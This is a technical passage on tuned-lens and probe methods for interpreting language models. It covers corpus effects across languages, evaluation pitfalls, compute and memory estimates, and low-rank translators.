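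A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of a base model, so the base model's lens may still fit it. Belrose and colleagues tested this with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They copied the translators from the LLaMA lens without further training and decoded their output with Vicuna's own unembedding. For comparison, they trained another lens directly on Vicuna. They trained both lenses on text from RedPajama.

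On chat data from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, there was no significant difference between the copied lens and the lens trained on Vicuna. On RedPajama, the copied lens had a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. The paper concludes that fine-tuning has only a minimal effect on the representations the lens uses, and that practitioners have less need to train a new lens for every fine-tuned model.

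The figure of 0.3 bits per byte looks small beside most lens results because those are per token. If a token averages four bytes, 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits per token, or about 0.83 nats. The full tuned lens for GPT-2 described earlier had an average KL divergence of 0.54 nats over all its layers. The comparison is rough, because the models are different and 0.3 is the worst case rather than the average. Still, a loss of that size at a layer of interest would justify training a new lens.

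Both lenses in the chat comparison were trained on RedPajama. They did equally well on chat data, so copying the translators did no measurable harm there, but this result doesn't show how either would compare with a lens trained on conversations.

This comparison would be most useful for models with a chat template, whose marker tokens don't occur in ordinary web text. Researchers often read the model's state at one of these markers, just before the answer begins. Pettyjohn and colleagues' Llama lenses are for instruction-tuned models but were fitted on the Pile, so their translators were probably not trained on the markers. Adding some formatted conversations to the training text would be an easy precaution. A similar check would be worthwhile for a lens copied from a base model, especially if the fine-tuning was extensive, because the evidence that copying works comes from a single pair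 of models.

### Lenses fitted on English, Chinese and German

The strongest evidence that the corpus matters comes from *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which fitted lenses on texts in different languages and applied them to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the top token at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B was "London" with a lens fitted on English and "伦敦" (Chinese for London) with a lens fitted on Chinese.

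Most of these lenses were Jacobian lenses, which use a corpus to estimate how small changes in an intermediate vector affect the final layer on average. The others were translators fitted by ridge regression, which are closer to a tuned lens. None were tuned lenses trained on KL divergence. For the main comparison, each lens used 100 texts in one language from the web corpus C4. The researchers then compared the lenses' top tokens at the last position of the same prompts, using 80 prompts for English and Chinese.

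The table shows how often the top tokens differed, as a percentage. Where a heading gives two layers, the first is for Qwen3.5-9B and the second for Ministral-3-8B. Each lens used 100 texts unless the row gives another number.

| Lenses compared | Layer 21 / 22 | Layer 24 / 26 | Layer 26 / 28 | Layer 29 / 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese, Jacobian | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, Jacobian, 300 texts | 79 | 61 | 54 | 64 |
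| Qwen, English and German, Jacobian | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, ridge | 91 | 94 | 78 | 24 |
| Qwen, both English, Jacobian and ridge | 92 | 62 | 49 | 49 |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, Jacobian | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Ministral, both English, Jacobian | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ministral, both Chinese, Jacobian | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The last two rows are a control for random variation between samples of text. For Ministral, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts, and these disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. Such variation therefore explains little of the disagreement between English and Chinese. Tripling the number of texts for the Qwen lenses also hardly changed this disagreement. The German results, which exclude words that are similar in English and German, show that the effect does not depend on a different script.

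The evidence is less clear for the ridge translators because He and colleagues report no refits within one language. Each Ministral text had 128 tokens. If the texts for the ridge translators were as short, 100 of them would provide 12,800 tokens to fit 4,097 unknowns per output coordinate, or about three tokens per unknown. Some of the 91% to 94% disagreement could then be estimation error, which a tuned lens trained on 65 million tokens would largely avoid.

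Switching from a Jacobian lens to a ridge translator also changed the top token on 49% to 92% of prompts, even when both used English text. The fitting method can therefore matter about as much as the language, so tuned lenses may not show the same amount of disagreement.

The result matters for claims about which language a model uses internally. Researchers have taken English tokens at the middle layers on a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model works in English. He and colleagues identified the most frequent script across the layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, that script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. The split was less common with 300 texts, and it didn't appear in control prompts where the expected token was the same in both languages. The language of a lens's output is therefore weak evidence about which language the model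 computes in, unless lenses fitted on other languages give the same result.

Two lenses can give different top tokens that mean much the same thing. To measure this, He and colleagues broke each token's score into contributions from features shared across the vocabulary. They had learned these features from the rows of the unembedding, using some English text to guide the training, but independently of the texts used to fit the lenses. The same feature contributed most to the scores of "London" and "伦敦". Where the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. Comparing top tokens can therefore overstate how much the lenses disagree, but in many cases the main feature differed too.

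### How a corpus leaves a translator undetermined

Pettyjohn and colleagues point out that a translator only has to be accurate on the activations the model produces, which during training are its activations on the training text. Training doesn't determine the translator's effect along any direction in which those activations don't vary.

A toy model shows how this could produce the disagreement about London. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream, g, is +1 in English text and −1 in Chinese text. When the model is about to name the city, the score of "London" minus the score of "伦敦" is 5g in its final output. The lens has to learn this difference as

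b + wg

with a bias b and a weight w. In an English corpus, g is always 1, so any values with b + w = 5 fit perfectly. A penalty on w but not on b gives w = 0 and b = 5. The lens then favours "London" by 5 units on Chinese prompts too, making it about 148 times as likely as "伦敦". A lens fitted on Chinese in the same way gets b = −5 and always favours "伦敦".

Both lenses have a KL divergence of zero on new text in their own language, so the usual evaluation on held-out text from the same corpus would not reveal the problem. Training on both languages would give the correct solution, b = 0 and w = 5. Without a penalty, gradient descent on English text alone from b = w = 0 would end at b = w = 2.5, and the two words would tie on Chinese prompts. The lens's behaviour outside its corpus therefore depends on the starting point and the penalty, which researchers seldom choose with this in mind.

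Large general corpora reduce the risk because they contain some text in many languages and formats. But rare kinds of text have little influence on the average loss, so the translator may still handle them poorly. The subject matter of the corpus could have a similar effect to its language. He and colleagues propose testing whether conclusions about evaluation awareness depend on how often the fitting texts discuss oversight, while holding the language and the activations fixed.

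### What average KL can hide

Pettyjohn and colleagues found a negligible change in KL, and He and colleagues found large changes in top tokens. These results are compatible because an average over thousands of positions can stay almost the same even when the lens's output for a particular prompt changes completely.

Suppose the model gives "伦敦" a probability of 0.90 and "London" 0.05. One lens gives "伦敦" 0.60 and "London" 0.05, and the other swaps these two values. All other probabilities are the same. The second lens's KL divergence at this position is higher by

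0.85 × ln(0.60 / 0.05) = 2.1 nats

which is a very large error. If such positions make up one in a thousand of the evaluation tokens and the lenses are equally good elsewhere, the averages differ by only 0.002 nats. That is well below the 0.01-nat spread between random seeds mentioned earlier. Someone comparing the averages would reasonably call the difference negligible, while someone studying Chinese prompts would reach opposite conclusions with the two lenses.

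A small difference between two lenses can also change the top token. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change in the translator can reverse their order. Top-token disagreement can therefore exaggerate the difference between lenses, and average KL can hide it. Reporting the probabilities of the main candidates avoids both problems on a single prompt.

If the two corpora in Pettyjohn and colleagues' check were both broad collections of English text, the two studies would agree even more closely, because the English refits by He and colleagues also changed few top tokens. The corpus would then matter little if it covered the kind of text under study, and much more if it did not.

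### Narrow benchmarks and images

A lens fitted on a single benchmark may match the model closely on one kind of prompt and little else. For example, BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so a lens trained only at the position before the answer could assign 0.5 each to "yes" and "no" whatever the activations. If the model's own probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence would be 0.37 nats, as in the earlier two-token example. This is lower than the GPT-2 lens's average on general text, even though the BoolQ lens would have learned nothing about individual questions.

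A lens trained for one benchmark needs a simple baseline, such as the model's average output distribution at the same position. It also needs a test on other text before any wider use. A safer approach is to train on general text with a modest share in the benchmark's format, and to keep separate questions for evaluation.

For images, finding matching data may not be enough. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied language models that process text together with visual tokens, which are vectors of the model's width that a small trained network produces from an image encoder's output. GPT-5 judged whether any of a lens's top five words for a visual token matched the token's part of the image. In each of the nine main models, fewer than 25% of visual tokens passed this test at the early layers with the logit lens. A tuned lens did not improve the result.

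One likely explanation is that a tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's output at each position, and at the positions of the visual tokens that output need not describe the image. When Krojer and colleagues trained the connecting network, the loss counted only the words of the image's caption, so the language model never had to predict anything useful at those positions. Training the lens on more visual tokens would make it better at matching this unhelpful output.

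In an image of written words, the logit lens predicted "potato", a plausible next word, at a visual token showing "couch". A perfectly accurate tuned lens could make the same prediction, because it is trained to recover the model's prediction rather than to name what the token shows.

Krojer and colleagues had more success when they stored activations from 2.99 million image captions and looked for those closest to each visual token, a method that does not use the output vocabulary. In most of the nine models, this produced matching words for 60% to 85% of visual tokens at every layer.

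Krojer and colleagues' method has its own corpus, and they tested random subsets of it for three of the models. The share of interpretable tokens averaged 58% with 0.1% of the stored activations, 67% with 1% and 72% with all of them. Corpus size therefore mattered little above 1%. However, every subset came from the same image captions, and they acknowledge that this choice of text may influence the interpretations. Even a large corpus of legal contracts might give very different descriptions of a church tower.

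### Splitting the text

Documents should go into the training or evaluation set before they are cut into chunks. If a random 80/20 split instead assigns each chunk separately, and a five-chunk document has one chunk in the evaluation set, the probability that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The evaluation would then use text with the same author, topic and names as the training text. The training loop described earlier avoids this by setting evaluation documents aside before it joins and cuts the rest.

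With 65 million varied tokens, such leakage would probably change the average KL very little. It matters more for a small private collection that training repeats several times.

Even when a corpus is split correctly, duplicates can put the same text in more than one set. A news agency's report may appear on 50 websites, and a standard software licence may appear in thousands of code files. Exact copies are easy to remove with a hash, a short code computed from the text that is identical for identical documents. Finding near-copies requires comparing shared phrases. Duplicate removal should cover the whole collection before the split, because cleaning each set separately leaves copies shared between sets.

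Prompts for a later experiment should stay out of the training text, even though the lens uses no labels. This matters, for example, for a detector that flags prompts with unusual lens readings. If the lens was trained on the normal test prompts but not on the attacked versions, it might fit the normal ones better. The attacks would then look more unusual than they would against normal prompts the lens had never seen, and the detector's AUROC would be too high. Searching the corpus for long phrases from the test prompts catches most of this overlap, including copies of public benchmarks on web pages.

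### Reporting results by domain

A lens's average KL divergence depends on the mix of text in the evaluation set. Suppose 95% of the tokens are English and 5% Chinese. One lens has a KL divergence of 0.50 nats on English and 2.00 on Chinese, and another has 0.55 and 1.05. Both average 0.575 nats, but the second is much better for Chinese prompts. Reporting KL separately for each language, for code and for conversations would show such differences.

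Under the assumptions used earlier for evaluation samples, 32,000 tokens from each domain, in chunks of 1,024, give a standard error of about 0.02 nats, so six domains would need about 192,000 tokens. The logit lens's KL on each domain is a useful baseline, because some kinds of text are harder to decode than others at every layer.

If a conclusion depends on the top tokens for a few prompts, it is worth copying the design used by He and colleagues by training a second lens on different documents from the same corpus and a third on a different kind of text. The difference between the first two lenses shows how much the readings vary by chance, and any larger difference between the first and third is an effect of the corpus. If only the third lens changes the answer, the original reading depends on the choice of text and should not be attributed to the model alone.

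## Compute, memory and storage

Training a tuned lens for every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least half a day on one NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU. Running the same model over enough conversations to fit a concept probe takes about two minutes. Both figures are estimates based on the number of arithmetic operations. Most of the difference comes from decoding each lens's output into vocabulary scores.

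### Operations per token

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. The rule is approximate because it leaves out comparing positions in attention, which would add about 3% for Llama 3 8B on chunks of 2,048 tokens, and counts the embedding table, though the model only looks up entries in it.

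A lens has a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the translator takes 2d² operations and the unembedding takes 2dV. In the backward pass, the training signal travels from the V scores back through the unembedding, which takes another 2dV, and computing the gradient for the translator's matrix takes another 2d². The frozen weights need no gradients of their own. The total per lens is

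4d² + 4dV

For Llama 3 8B, with d = 4,096, V = 128,256 and 32 lenses, the operations per token are:

- running the model: 2 × 8.0 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰
- translators: 32 × 4 × 4,096² = 2.1 × 10⁹
- decoding: 32 × 4 × 4,096 × 128,256 = 6.7 × 10¹⁰

The total is about 8.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, and decoding accounts for nearly four fifths of them. The translators contain every trained parameter but take only 2.5% of the operations, because the vocabulary is 31 times as large as the model's width.

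The original budget of 65.5 million tokens therefore takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If training reaches 40% of an A100's peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the run takes 12 to 13 hours. The table gives estimates for other models under the same assumptions, with one full translator per layer.

| Model | Operations per token | Share spent on decoding | A100 hours for 65.5 million tokens |
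|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 87% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.5 × 10¹⁰ | 79% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 67% | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 × 10¹² | 53% | 290 |

Decoding takes a smaller share of the compute in larger models because the compute needed to decode one vector grows in proportion to the model's width, while the compute needed to run the model grows faster.

Training lenses at only eight of the 32 layers would cut the 8B model's compute to 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, 39% of the full amount, and shorten the run to about five hours.

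### The cost of a concept probe

A concept probe needs only forward passes through the model and no decoding. Llama 3 8B needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations to process 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. This is about 1/350 of the computation for the full set of lenses, and it takes roughly two minutes on an A100 under the same assumptions.

Fitting the probe adds almost no compute. One gradient step on 1,000 vectors of width 4,096 takes about 16 million operations. A thousand steps take about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, as many as running the model on a single token.

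If the researcher has already chosen a layer, they can stop the forward pass there. For a probe at layer 16 of 32, this roughly halves the computation. It also avoids computing vocabulary scores, which the probe doesn't use. Standard software often computes these scores at every position by default, and for a conversation of 1,000 tokens they take about 0.5 GB in 32-bit precision.

### Measured training times

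Published runs offer a check on these estimates. levmckinney (2023) logged a full run of the original recipe on Pythia-160M in *pythia-160m-deduped*, on an experiment-tracking site. The run took 3 hours and 39 minutes on one NVIDIA A10, a smaller card than the A100.

Lombardo and colleagues trained their lenses on a server with two NVIDIA L40S GPUs. Training took a few hours for the 1B models and up to about four days for the 32B models. Evaluation took up to a day and a half for the 32B models.

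Pettyjohn and colleagues report compute in node-hours, where a node is a machine with four A100s. The 8B run used about 20 node-hours across ten nodes, so it would have taken about two hours. The 70B run used about 360 node-hours across 24 nodes, so it would have taken about 15 hours.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | GPUs | Lenses | Tokens (millions) | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per lens per million tokens |
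|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 A10 | 12 | 65.5 | 3.6 | 17 |
| 32B models | 2 L40S | 64 | 131 | about 190 | 82 |
| Llama 8B | 40 A100 | 194 | 81.9 | about 80 | 18 |
| Llama 70B | 96 A100 | 482 | 98.3 | about 1,440 | 109 |

The GPU-hours are not comparable, because the runs differ in the number of lenses and tokens. The Llama 8B run trained six lenses per layer, plus one at the embeddings and one at the final normalisation, so its 80 GPU-hours do not show that the estimate of 12.5 hours is far too low.

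Dividing by the number of lenses and tokens, as in the last column, makes the runs only partly comparable, because the GPUs differ in speed and a lens on a wider model takes more compute per token. The Llama runs also used low-rank translators and a loss computed over only part of the vocabulary, both meant to reduce compute. The other runs used full translators and the full KL divergence.

It is more useful to compare the share of the GPU's peak speed that each run reached. If the A10's 16-bit peak is 125 trillion operations per second, the Pythia run reached about 9% of it. With 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and a peak of 362 trillion operations per second per card, the runs on the 32B models reached between 11% and 14%, depending on the size of the vocabulary. Pettyjohn and colleagues also measured a training speed of 60,849 tokens per second for GPT-2 Small with the full KL divergence on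 four A100s, which is about 10% of peak.

Small models use a GPU inefficiently because their matrices are too small to occupy all of it. The operation count also leaves out the softmax and the logarithms in the loss. These take little arithmetic, but each reads or writes the whole table of vocabulary scores, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory.

For Llama 8B, the share was about 39% if the run computed every vocabulary score in both the forward and backward passes. Only one of the study's two partial-vocabulary losses does this, and it is unclear which one the reported resource use refers to. If the run skipped most of the scores, it did less arithmetic, so the share was lower.

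The 40% assumption is therefore optimistic. At 10%, the 8B lenses would take about 50 hours on one A100 instead of 12.5, so it is sensible to time a few optimizer steps before planning a full run. The timing should exclude the first step, which can be unusually slow because of software setup.

Splitting a model across many machines can reduce the speed further. A lens on the 70B model requires about twice as many operations per token as one on the 8B model, but it took six times as many GPU-seconds. Each GPU could hold the whole 8B model, while the 70B model was divided among 96 GPUs, which had to exchange weights throughout every pass. This probably explains much of the gap.

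The eight-step test on Llama 405B is an extreme case. Each step processed 24,576 tokens in about five and a half minutes. At that speed, 65.5 million tokens would take ten days on 96 GPUs, or more than 23,000 GPU-hours, compared with 290 in the estimate above. Each GPU processed only one 256-token sequence per step, so the time spent moving weights was spread over very few tokens. A real run would use larger batches and should be much faster per token.

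### GPU memory

Four things take up most of the memory during lens training:

- the frozen model's weights
- the translators, with their gradients and the optimizer's records
- the vocabulary scores and the quantities computed from them
- the activations saved at each hookpoint until its lens has used them

Each of the model's weights takes two bytes in 16-bit precision. A frozen model needs no gradients or optimizer state, which would take several times as much memory as the weights.

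For translators trained with Adam or AdamW, Pettyjohn and colleagues count 12 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and the optimizer's two running averages take four bytes each. They checked this on GPT-2, where removing 5.9 million trained parameters reduced the measured peak memory by 0.07 GB, as expected. Software that keeps the weights and gradients in 32-bit precision needs 16 bytes per parameter.

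The vocabulary scores take an estimated seven bytes of memory per token per vocabulary item. The estimate comes from the difference in peak memory between a GPT-2 run that scored the whole vocabulary and one that scored 512 items. It covers one lens at a time.

The table applies these figures to one full translator per layer, trained with AdamW on 2,048 tokens at a time. All values are estimates.

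| Memory (GB) | Llama 3 8B, 32 lenses | Llama 3.3 70B, 80 lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 16 | 141 |
| Translators and optimizer | 6.4 | 64 |
| Vocabulary scores | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Saved activations | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Total | 25 | 210 |

The 8B model and its 537 million translator parameters should fit on one A100 with 40 GB, with some room left for temporary data. In the closest measurement, which used 194 low-rank lenses on the same model and number of tokens with the full KL divergence, memory use peaked at 24.4 GB. Doubling the sequence length to 2,048 tokens raised the peak to 31.9 GB, and doubling it again exceeded the card's memory.

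The memory used by vocabulary scores is the easiest to control because it grows with the number of tokens processed at once. Processing a whole batch of 262,144 tokens at once would take about 235 GB for the scores alone. Accumulating gradients over 128 passes of 2,048 tokens reduces this to 1.8 GB, provided the program discards each lens's scores before computing the next lens's. Keeping the scores of all 32 lenses until the end of the pass would take 59 GB.

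The main obstacle for the 70B model is the memory for its translators, which smaller passes don't reduce. The 80 translators have 5.4 billion parameters and need 64 GB. Dividing the model among eight 80 GB cards would not be enough with the Tuned Lens library, because it copies the whole lens to every card. Each card would need 64 GB for the lens and about 18 GB for model weights, a total of about 82 GB.

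Dividing the optimizer's running averages among the eight GPUs would reduce the lens's memory use to about 27 GB per GPU. Each GPU could also train the translators for different layers, since no translator depends on another. Pettyjohn and colleagues describe full translators as untrainable at 70B, but this applies to their set-up, which keeps all the translators on a single 40 GB device.

Lombardo and colleagues must have had the same problem with their 32B lenses. Half of the model's weights take about 32 GB and a full set of translators about 20 GB, which together exceed the 48 GB on each of their cards. They don't explain how they made it fit. They may have moved part of the model to the server's 1 TB of main memory. Tuned Lens offers this option with a warning that it slows training substantially, so it might account for some of the four days.

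Saved activations can take up a large share of GPU memory when there are many hookpoints. In the 70B run, each GPU processed 2,048 tokens at a time with 482 lenses. Storing one vector of width 8,192 per token and hookpoint takes 16 GB in 16-bit precision, almost half of the measured peak of about 35 GB. The GPU's share of the model's weights took up only about 1.5 GB.

A concept probe needs much less memory. An 8B model's weights still take 16 GB, but the probe has about four thousand parameters, and a researcher can train it later on an ordinary computer without loading the model.

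### Saving activations to disk

Each layer of Llama 3 8B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, or 8,192 bytes in 16-bit precision. All 32 layers produce

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token

which happens to be the same number as the tokens in a standard lens batch. The table shows what this means for different datasets.

| What is saved | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 conversations, one vector each | 16 MB | 0.5 GB |
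| 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens, every token | 16 GB | 524 GB |
| 65.5 million tokens for a lens | 0.5 TB | 17 TB |

A concept probe with last-token or mean pooling needs only one vector per conversation per layer, so the activations from every layer fit in a file of about 0.5 GB. Without this file, the model would have to be rerun for each of the 5,125 fits in the nested cross-validation described earlier. At two minutes per fit for 1,000 conversations, that would take about a week.

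Probes with softmax or attention pooling need a vector for every token, which takes a thousand times as much space for conversations of this length. Saving a few promising layers is then more practical than saving all of them. A researcher could use mean-pooled probes to choose those layers.

Saving activations in the model's own number format avoids overflow from conversion. Many models run in bfloat16, which can represent very large numbers. The float16 format takes the same space but can't represent values above 65,504, so converting to it could turn an outlier coordinate into infinity.

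Saving activations makes little sense for a tuned lens, even if 17 TB of disk space is available. Reading that much data at 2 GB per second takes about 2.4 hours, which is no faster than running the 8B model over the same 65.5 million tokens (about 2.3 hours at 40% of the A100's peak). Training would still require decoding, its most compute-intensive part. Training also normally uses each token only once, so the saved activations would not be reused.

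Lens training therefore uses the activations and target distributions during the forward pass and then discards them. Saving a distribution over 128,256 vocabulary items would take another 257 kB per token, about as much as the activations from all 32 layers together. A small lens experiment that does save activations can store the last layer's vector instead of the distribution, because the frozen normalisation and unembedding can recompute the distribution from it.

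Trained lenses and probes take up little space by comparison. At four bytes per parameter, the 80 translators for the 70B model take up about 21 GB, and a concept probe for the 8B model takes up 16 kB.

### Shared and separate training

Training the 32 lenses for Llama 3 8B together, on the same pass through the model, takes 8.5 × 10¹⁰ operations per token and an estimated 12.5 hours. Training them one after another would repeat that pass 32 times, raising the total to about 5.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token and the estimated time to 85 hours.

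A comparison in *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be in practice. *Counting Circuits* examines how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, counts objects. The model has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, and the researchers wanted to decode every head's output into words.

HeadLens trains one translator per layer on the combined output of the layer's heads, then uses it to decode each head's contribution separately, with no further training. The alternative, a version of Attention Lens, trains a separate map for each of the 784 heads. Both were trained on 2,000 synthetic images of coloured polygons, using an RTX A6000.

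| | Shared translators | Separate maps |
|---|---|---|
| Number trained | 28 | 784 |
| Parameters in each | 12.8 million | 0.46 million |
| Total parameters | 360 million | 362 million |
| Training steps | 14,000 | 235,200 |
| Time | 37.9 seconds | 2,385.1 seconds |

The separate maps took 63 times as long, even though both methods have about the same number of parameters. On a second set of images, showing black dots, they took 58 times as long. This fits the operation count above, in which the amount of computation depends mostly on how many vectors the lenses decode and very little on the size of the translators.

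The number of steps accounts for only a factor of 17. Each step also took almost four times as long with the separate maps (10.1 milliseconds against 2.7), although each map is much smaller than a translator. Che and colleagues attribute the slower training to setting up the optimizer, loading the data and running forward and backward passes again for each map. Training all 784 maps on the same pass could avoid much of this, but it would still require decoding 784 vectors per token instead of 28.

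The shared translators save time, but they also measure something different from the separate maps. A separate map learns to predict the model's final output from one head, using whatever information that head contains. On average, its top token matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the shared translators. Che and colleagues argue that the higher score is misleading for their purpose, because it makes almost every head look important for counting. The extra time for separate maps may be justified when the goal is to find out how much about the answer can be recovered from each head.

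## Low-rank translators and partial-vocabulary losses

Low-rank translators and partial-vocabulary losses reduce the memory needed to train a tuned lens. A low-rank translator has far fewer weights than a full d × d matrix, so the translator and its optimizer state take less memory. A partial-vocabulary loss compares the lens with the model on only part of the vocabulary, which reduces the memory needed for vocabulary scores. Researchers can use either method alone.

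### The low-rank translator

A full translator is the identity plus a d × d correction. The low-rank version builds the correction from two thin matrices:

Aₗ = I + (α/r) C D

D is an r × d matrix, C is a d × r matrix, and α is a fixed number that sets the scale. Pettyjohn and colleagues use α = r, so the scaling factor is 1. D takes r weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, and C turns these r numbers back into a vector of width d. The correction can therefore depend on only r features of the activation and point in only r directions. Apart from the bias, the rest of the activation passes through unchanged.

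C and D have dr weights each and the bias has d, so a translator has 2dr + d parameters. For Llama 3 8B and r = 64, that is 528,384 parameters, about 3% of the 16.8 million in a full translator. Training starts with D random and C at zero, so the lens is initially a logit lens. If both started at zero, they would never change, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other.

Low-rank translators need much less memory but train hardly any faster. With AdamW, the translators for all 32 layers take about 0.2 GB instead of 6.4 GB, but the full-rank translators accounted for only 2.5% of the operations in the earlier count. Since 6.4 GB fits on one large GPU, low rank matters mostly for bigger models and for lenses at many hookpoints.

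### How much rank a lens needs

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses of nine different ranks on GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, and compared them with a full tuned lens. The table shows six of these ranks. KL divergences are in nats, and the last column gives the share of positions where the lens shares its top token with the full lens.

| Rank | Weights (% of full) | KL, first four layers | KL, mean of 12 layers | KL, last layer | Same top token (%) |
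|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.747 | 1.037 | 0.076 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.339 | 0.799 | 0.055 | 57.0 |
| 32 | 8.3 | 1.170 | 0.696 | 0.048 | 65.5 |
| 64 | 16.7 | 1.019 | 0.600 | 0.043 | 70.3 |
| 128 | 33.3 | 0.983 | 0.574 | 0.040 | 74.6 |
| 384 | 100 | 0.926 | 0.539 | 0.036 | 79.3 |
| Full | 100 | not reported | 0.543 | 0.041 | 100 |

At the last layer, a rank-8 lens is within 0.014 nats of the full lens. The earliest layers are the hardest to fit. At the first layer, the rank-64 lens matches the full lens's top token at only 56.7% of positions. The team recommends rank 64 as a default, and 64 or higher for work on early layers.

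Rank 384 is a useful check because this lens has as many weights as the full one (2 × 768 × 384 = 768²). Its KL is slightly lower, but the difference is smaller than the spread between random seeds. The two lenses still disagree on the top token at about a fifth of positions. A lens can therefore be just as good as a particular full lens while agreeing with it at well below 100% of positions, so the 70.3% agreement at rank 64 is less worrying than it looks. Comparing two full lenses trained with different seeds would show how much agreement to expect.

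It is unclear how the required rank grows with model size. Rank 64 is 8.3% of GPT-2's width, but 1.6% of Llama 3 8B's and 0.8% of Llama 3 70B's.

In *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026) set the rank to d/32, where d is the model's width, so a model of width 4,096 gets a rank of 128. They trained lenses on OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters. The absolute difference in KL between the low-rank and full lenses, measured at each layer, averaged 0.12 nats for OLMo, 0.14 for Gemma and 0.15 for Qwen.

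They consider this loss negligible. It is about the same as on GPT-2, where rank 32 (4% of the width) was on average 0.15 nats worse than full rank. On GPT-2, that was an increase of more than a quarter over full rank, which would matter to someone reading individual predictions.

The paper also claims that its translators save over 95% of the parameters and scale linearly with the width. But under its rule of r = d/32, a translator has 2d × d/32 = d²/16 weights, which is 93.75% fewer than a full d × d matrix, and the number still grows with the square of the width. The scaling is linear only if the rank stays fixed.

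Trimigno and colleagues also copied lenses from three base models to their instruction-tuned versions without retraining, which adds to the evidence from LLaMA and Vicuna. Compared with full lenses trained on the tuned models, the copied full lenses differed by 0.06 to 0.13 nats and the copied low-rank lenses by 0.16 to 0.28. The low-rank figures include the loss from using low rank, so copying probably accounts for only part of the difference.

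*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses an even smaller translator, a diagonal matrix, which rescales each coordinate separately and cannot rotate the activation. Failing to decode something with this translator seems to be weaker negative evidence than failing with a low-rank one, because the low-rank translator is more powerful and might still succeed. The paper argues the opposite. It also describes a residual stream that gradually rotates towards the unembedding's coordinates, and a diagonal translator can't correct that rotation.

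### Are full translators low-rank anyway?

Trimigno and colleagues justify their method by calling the maps of ordinary tuned lenses "intrinsically low-rank", but Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the correction in a full GPT-2 lens is not low-rank. Both groups still trained low-rank lenses that work.

The dispute is about singular values. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into d directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The best rank-r approximation keeps only the r strongest directions. The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values.

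For the OLMo lenses, Trimigno and colleagues report three measures:

- an effective rank below 3% of the width
- most of the energy in the strongest half of the directions
- a participation ratio near half of the width

The second and third are weak evidence for low rank, because a matrix of independent random numbers gives similar results. By the standard theory of large random matrices, the strongest half of such a matrix's directions hold about 89% of the energy, and its participation ratio, calculated from the squared singular values, is exactly half the width.

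The first and third measures also conflict. Both estimate how many directions matter. If the singular values, as shares of their total, are p₁ to p_d, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) and the participation ratio is 1/Σ pᵢ². For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, they are 2.83 and 2.67. The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and using squared singular values only lowers it. So under these definitions, the same matrix can't have an effective rank of 3% and a participation ratio of 50%. The paper gives no formulas, so it may have used other definitions.

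Pettyjohn and colleagues tested this more directly by truncating a trained lens. The best rank-64 approximation of the full correction kept 59% of its energy. A random matrix of this size would keep about 27% (calculated from the same theory), so the correction is more concentrated than noise, but 41% of its energy lies outside the 64 strongest directions. Truncation raised the last layer's KL by 54%, to about 0.063 nats, which is worse than the 0.057 reached by a lens trained at rank 4. A lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens.

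Lombardo and colleagues, from the same group as the low-rank lens, say truncation would be safe if the average KL divergence between the predictions of the full and truncated lenses were small. They cite the success of low-rank training as evidence that a few directions dominate. But training a lens at low rank is different from truncating a full one, and on GPT-2 only low-rank training worked well. Nobody appears to have run the truncation test on the OLMo or Qwen lenses, which could behave differently.

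### How a low-rank solution can exist beside a full-rank one

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose d = 2, and every activation has the form (t, 0). The correction has to turn it into (0, t). Two matrices that do this are

[0, 0; 1, 0] and [0, 2; 1, 0]

The first matrix has rank 1. The second has rank 2, with singular values of 2 and 1, but gives the same output because the input is always zero in the direction that the 2 scales. Its best rank-1 approximation keeps only the 2, which removes the whole correction even though it preserves 80% of the energy (the sum of squared singular values).

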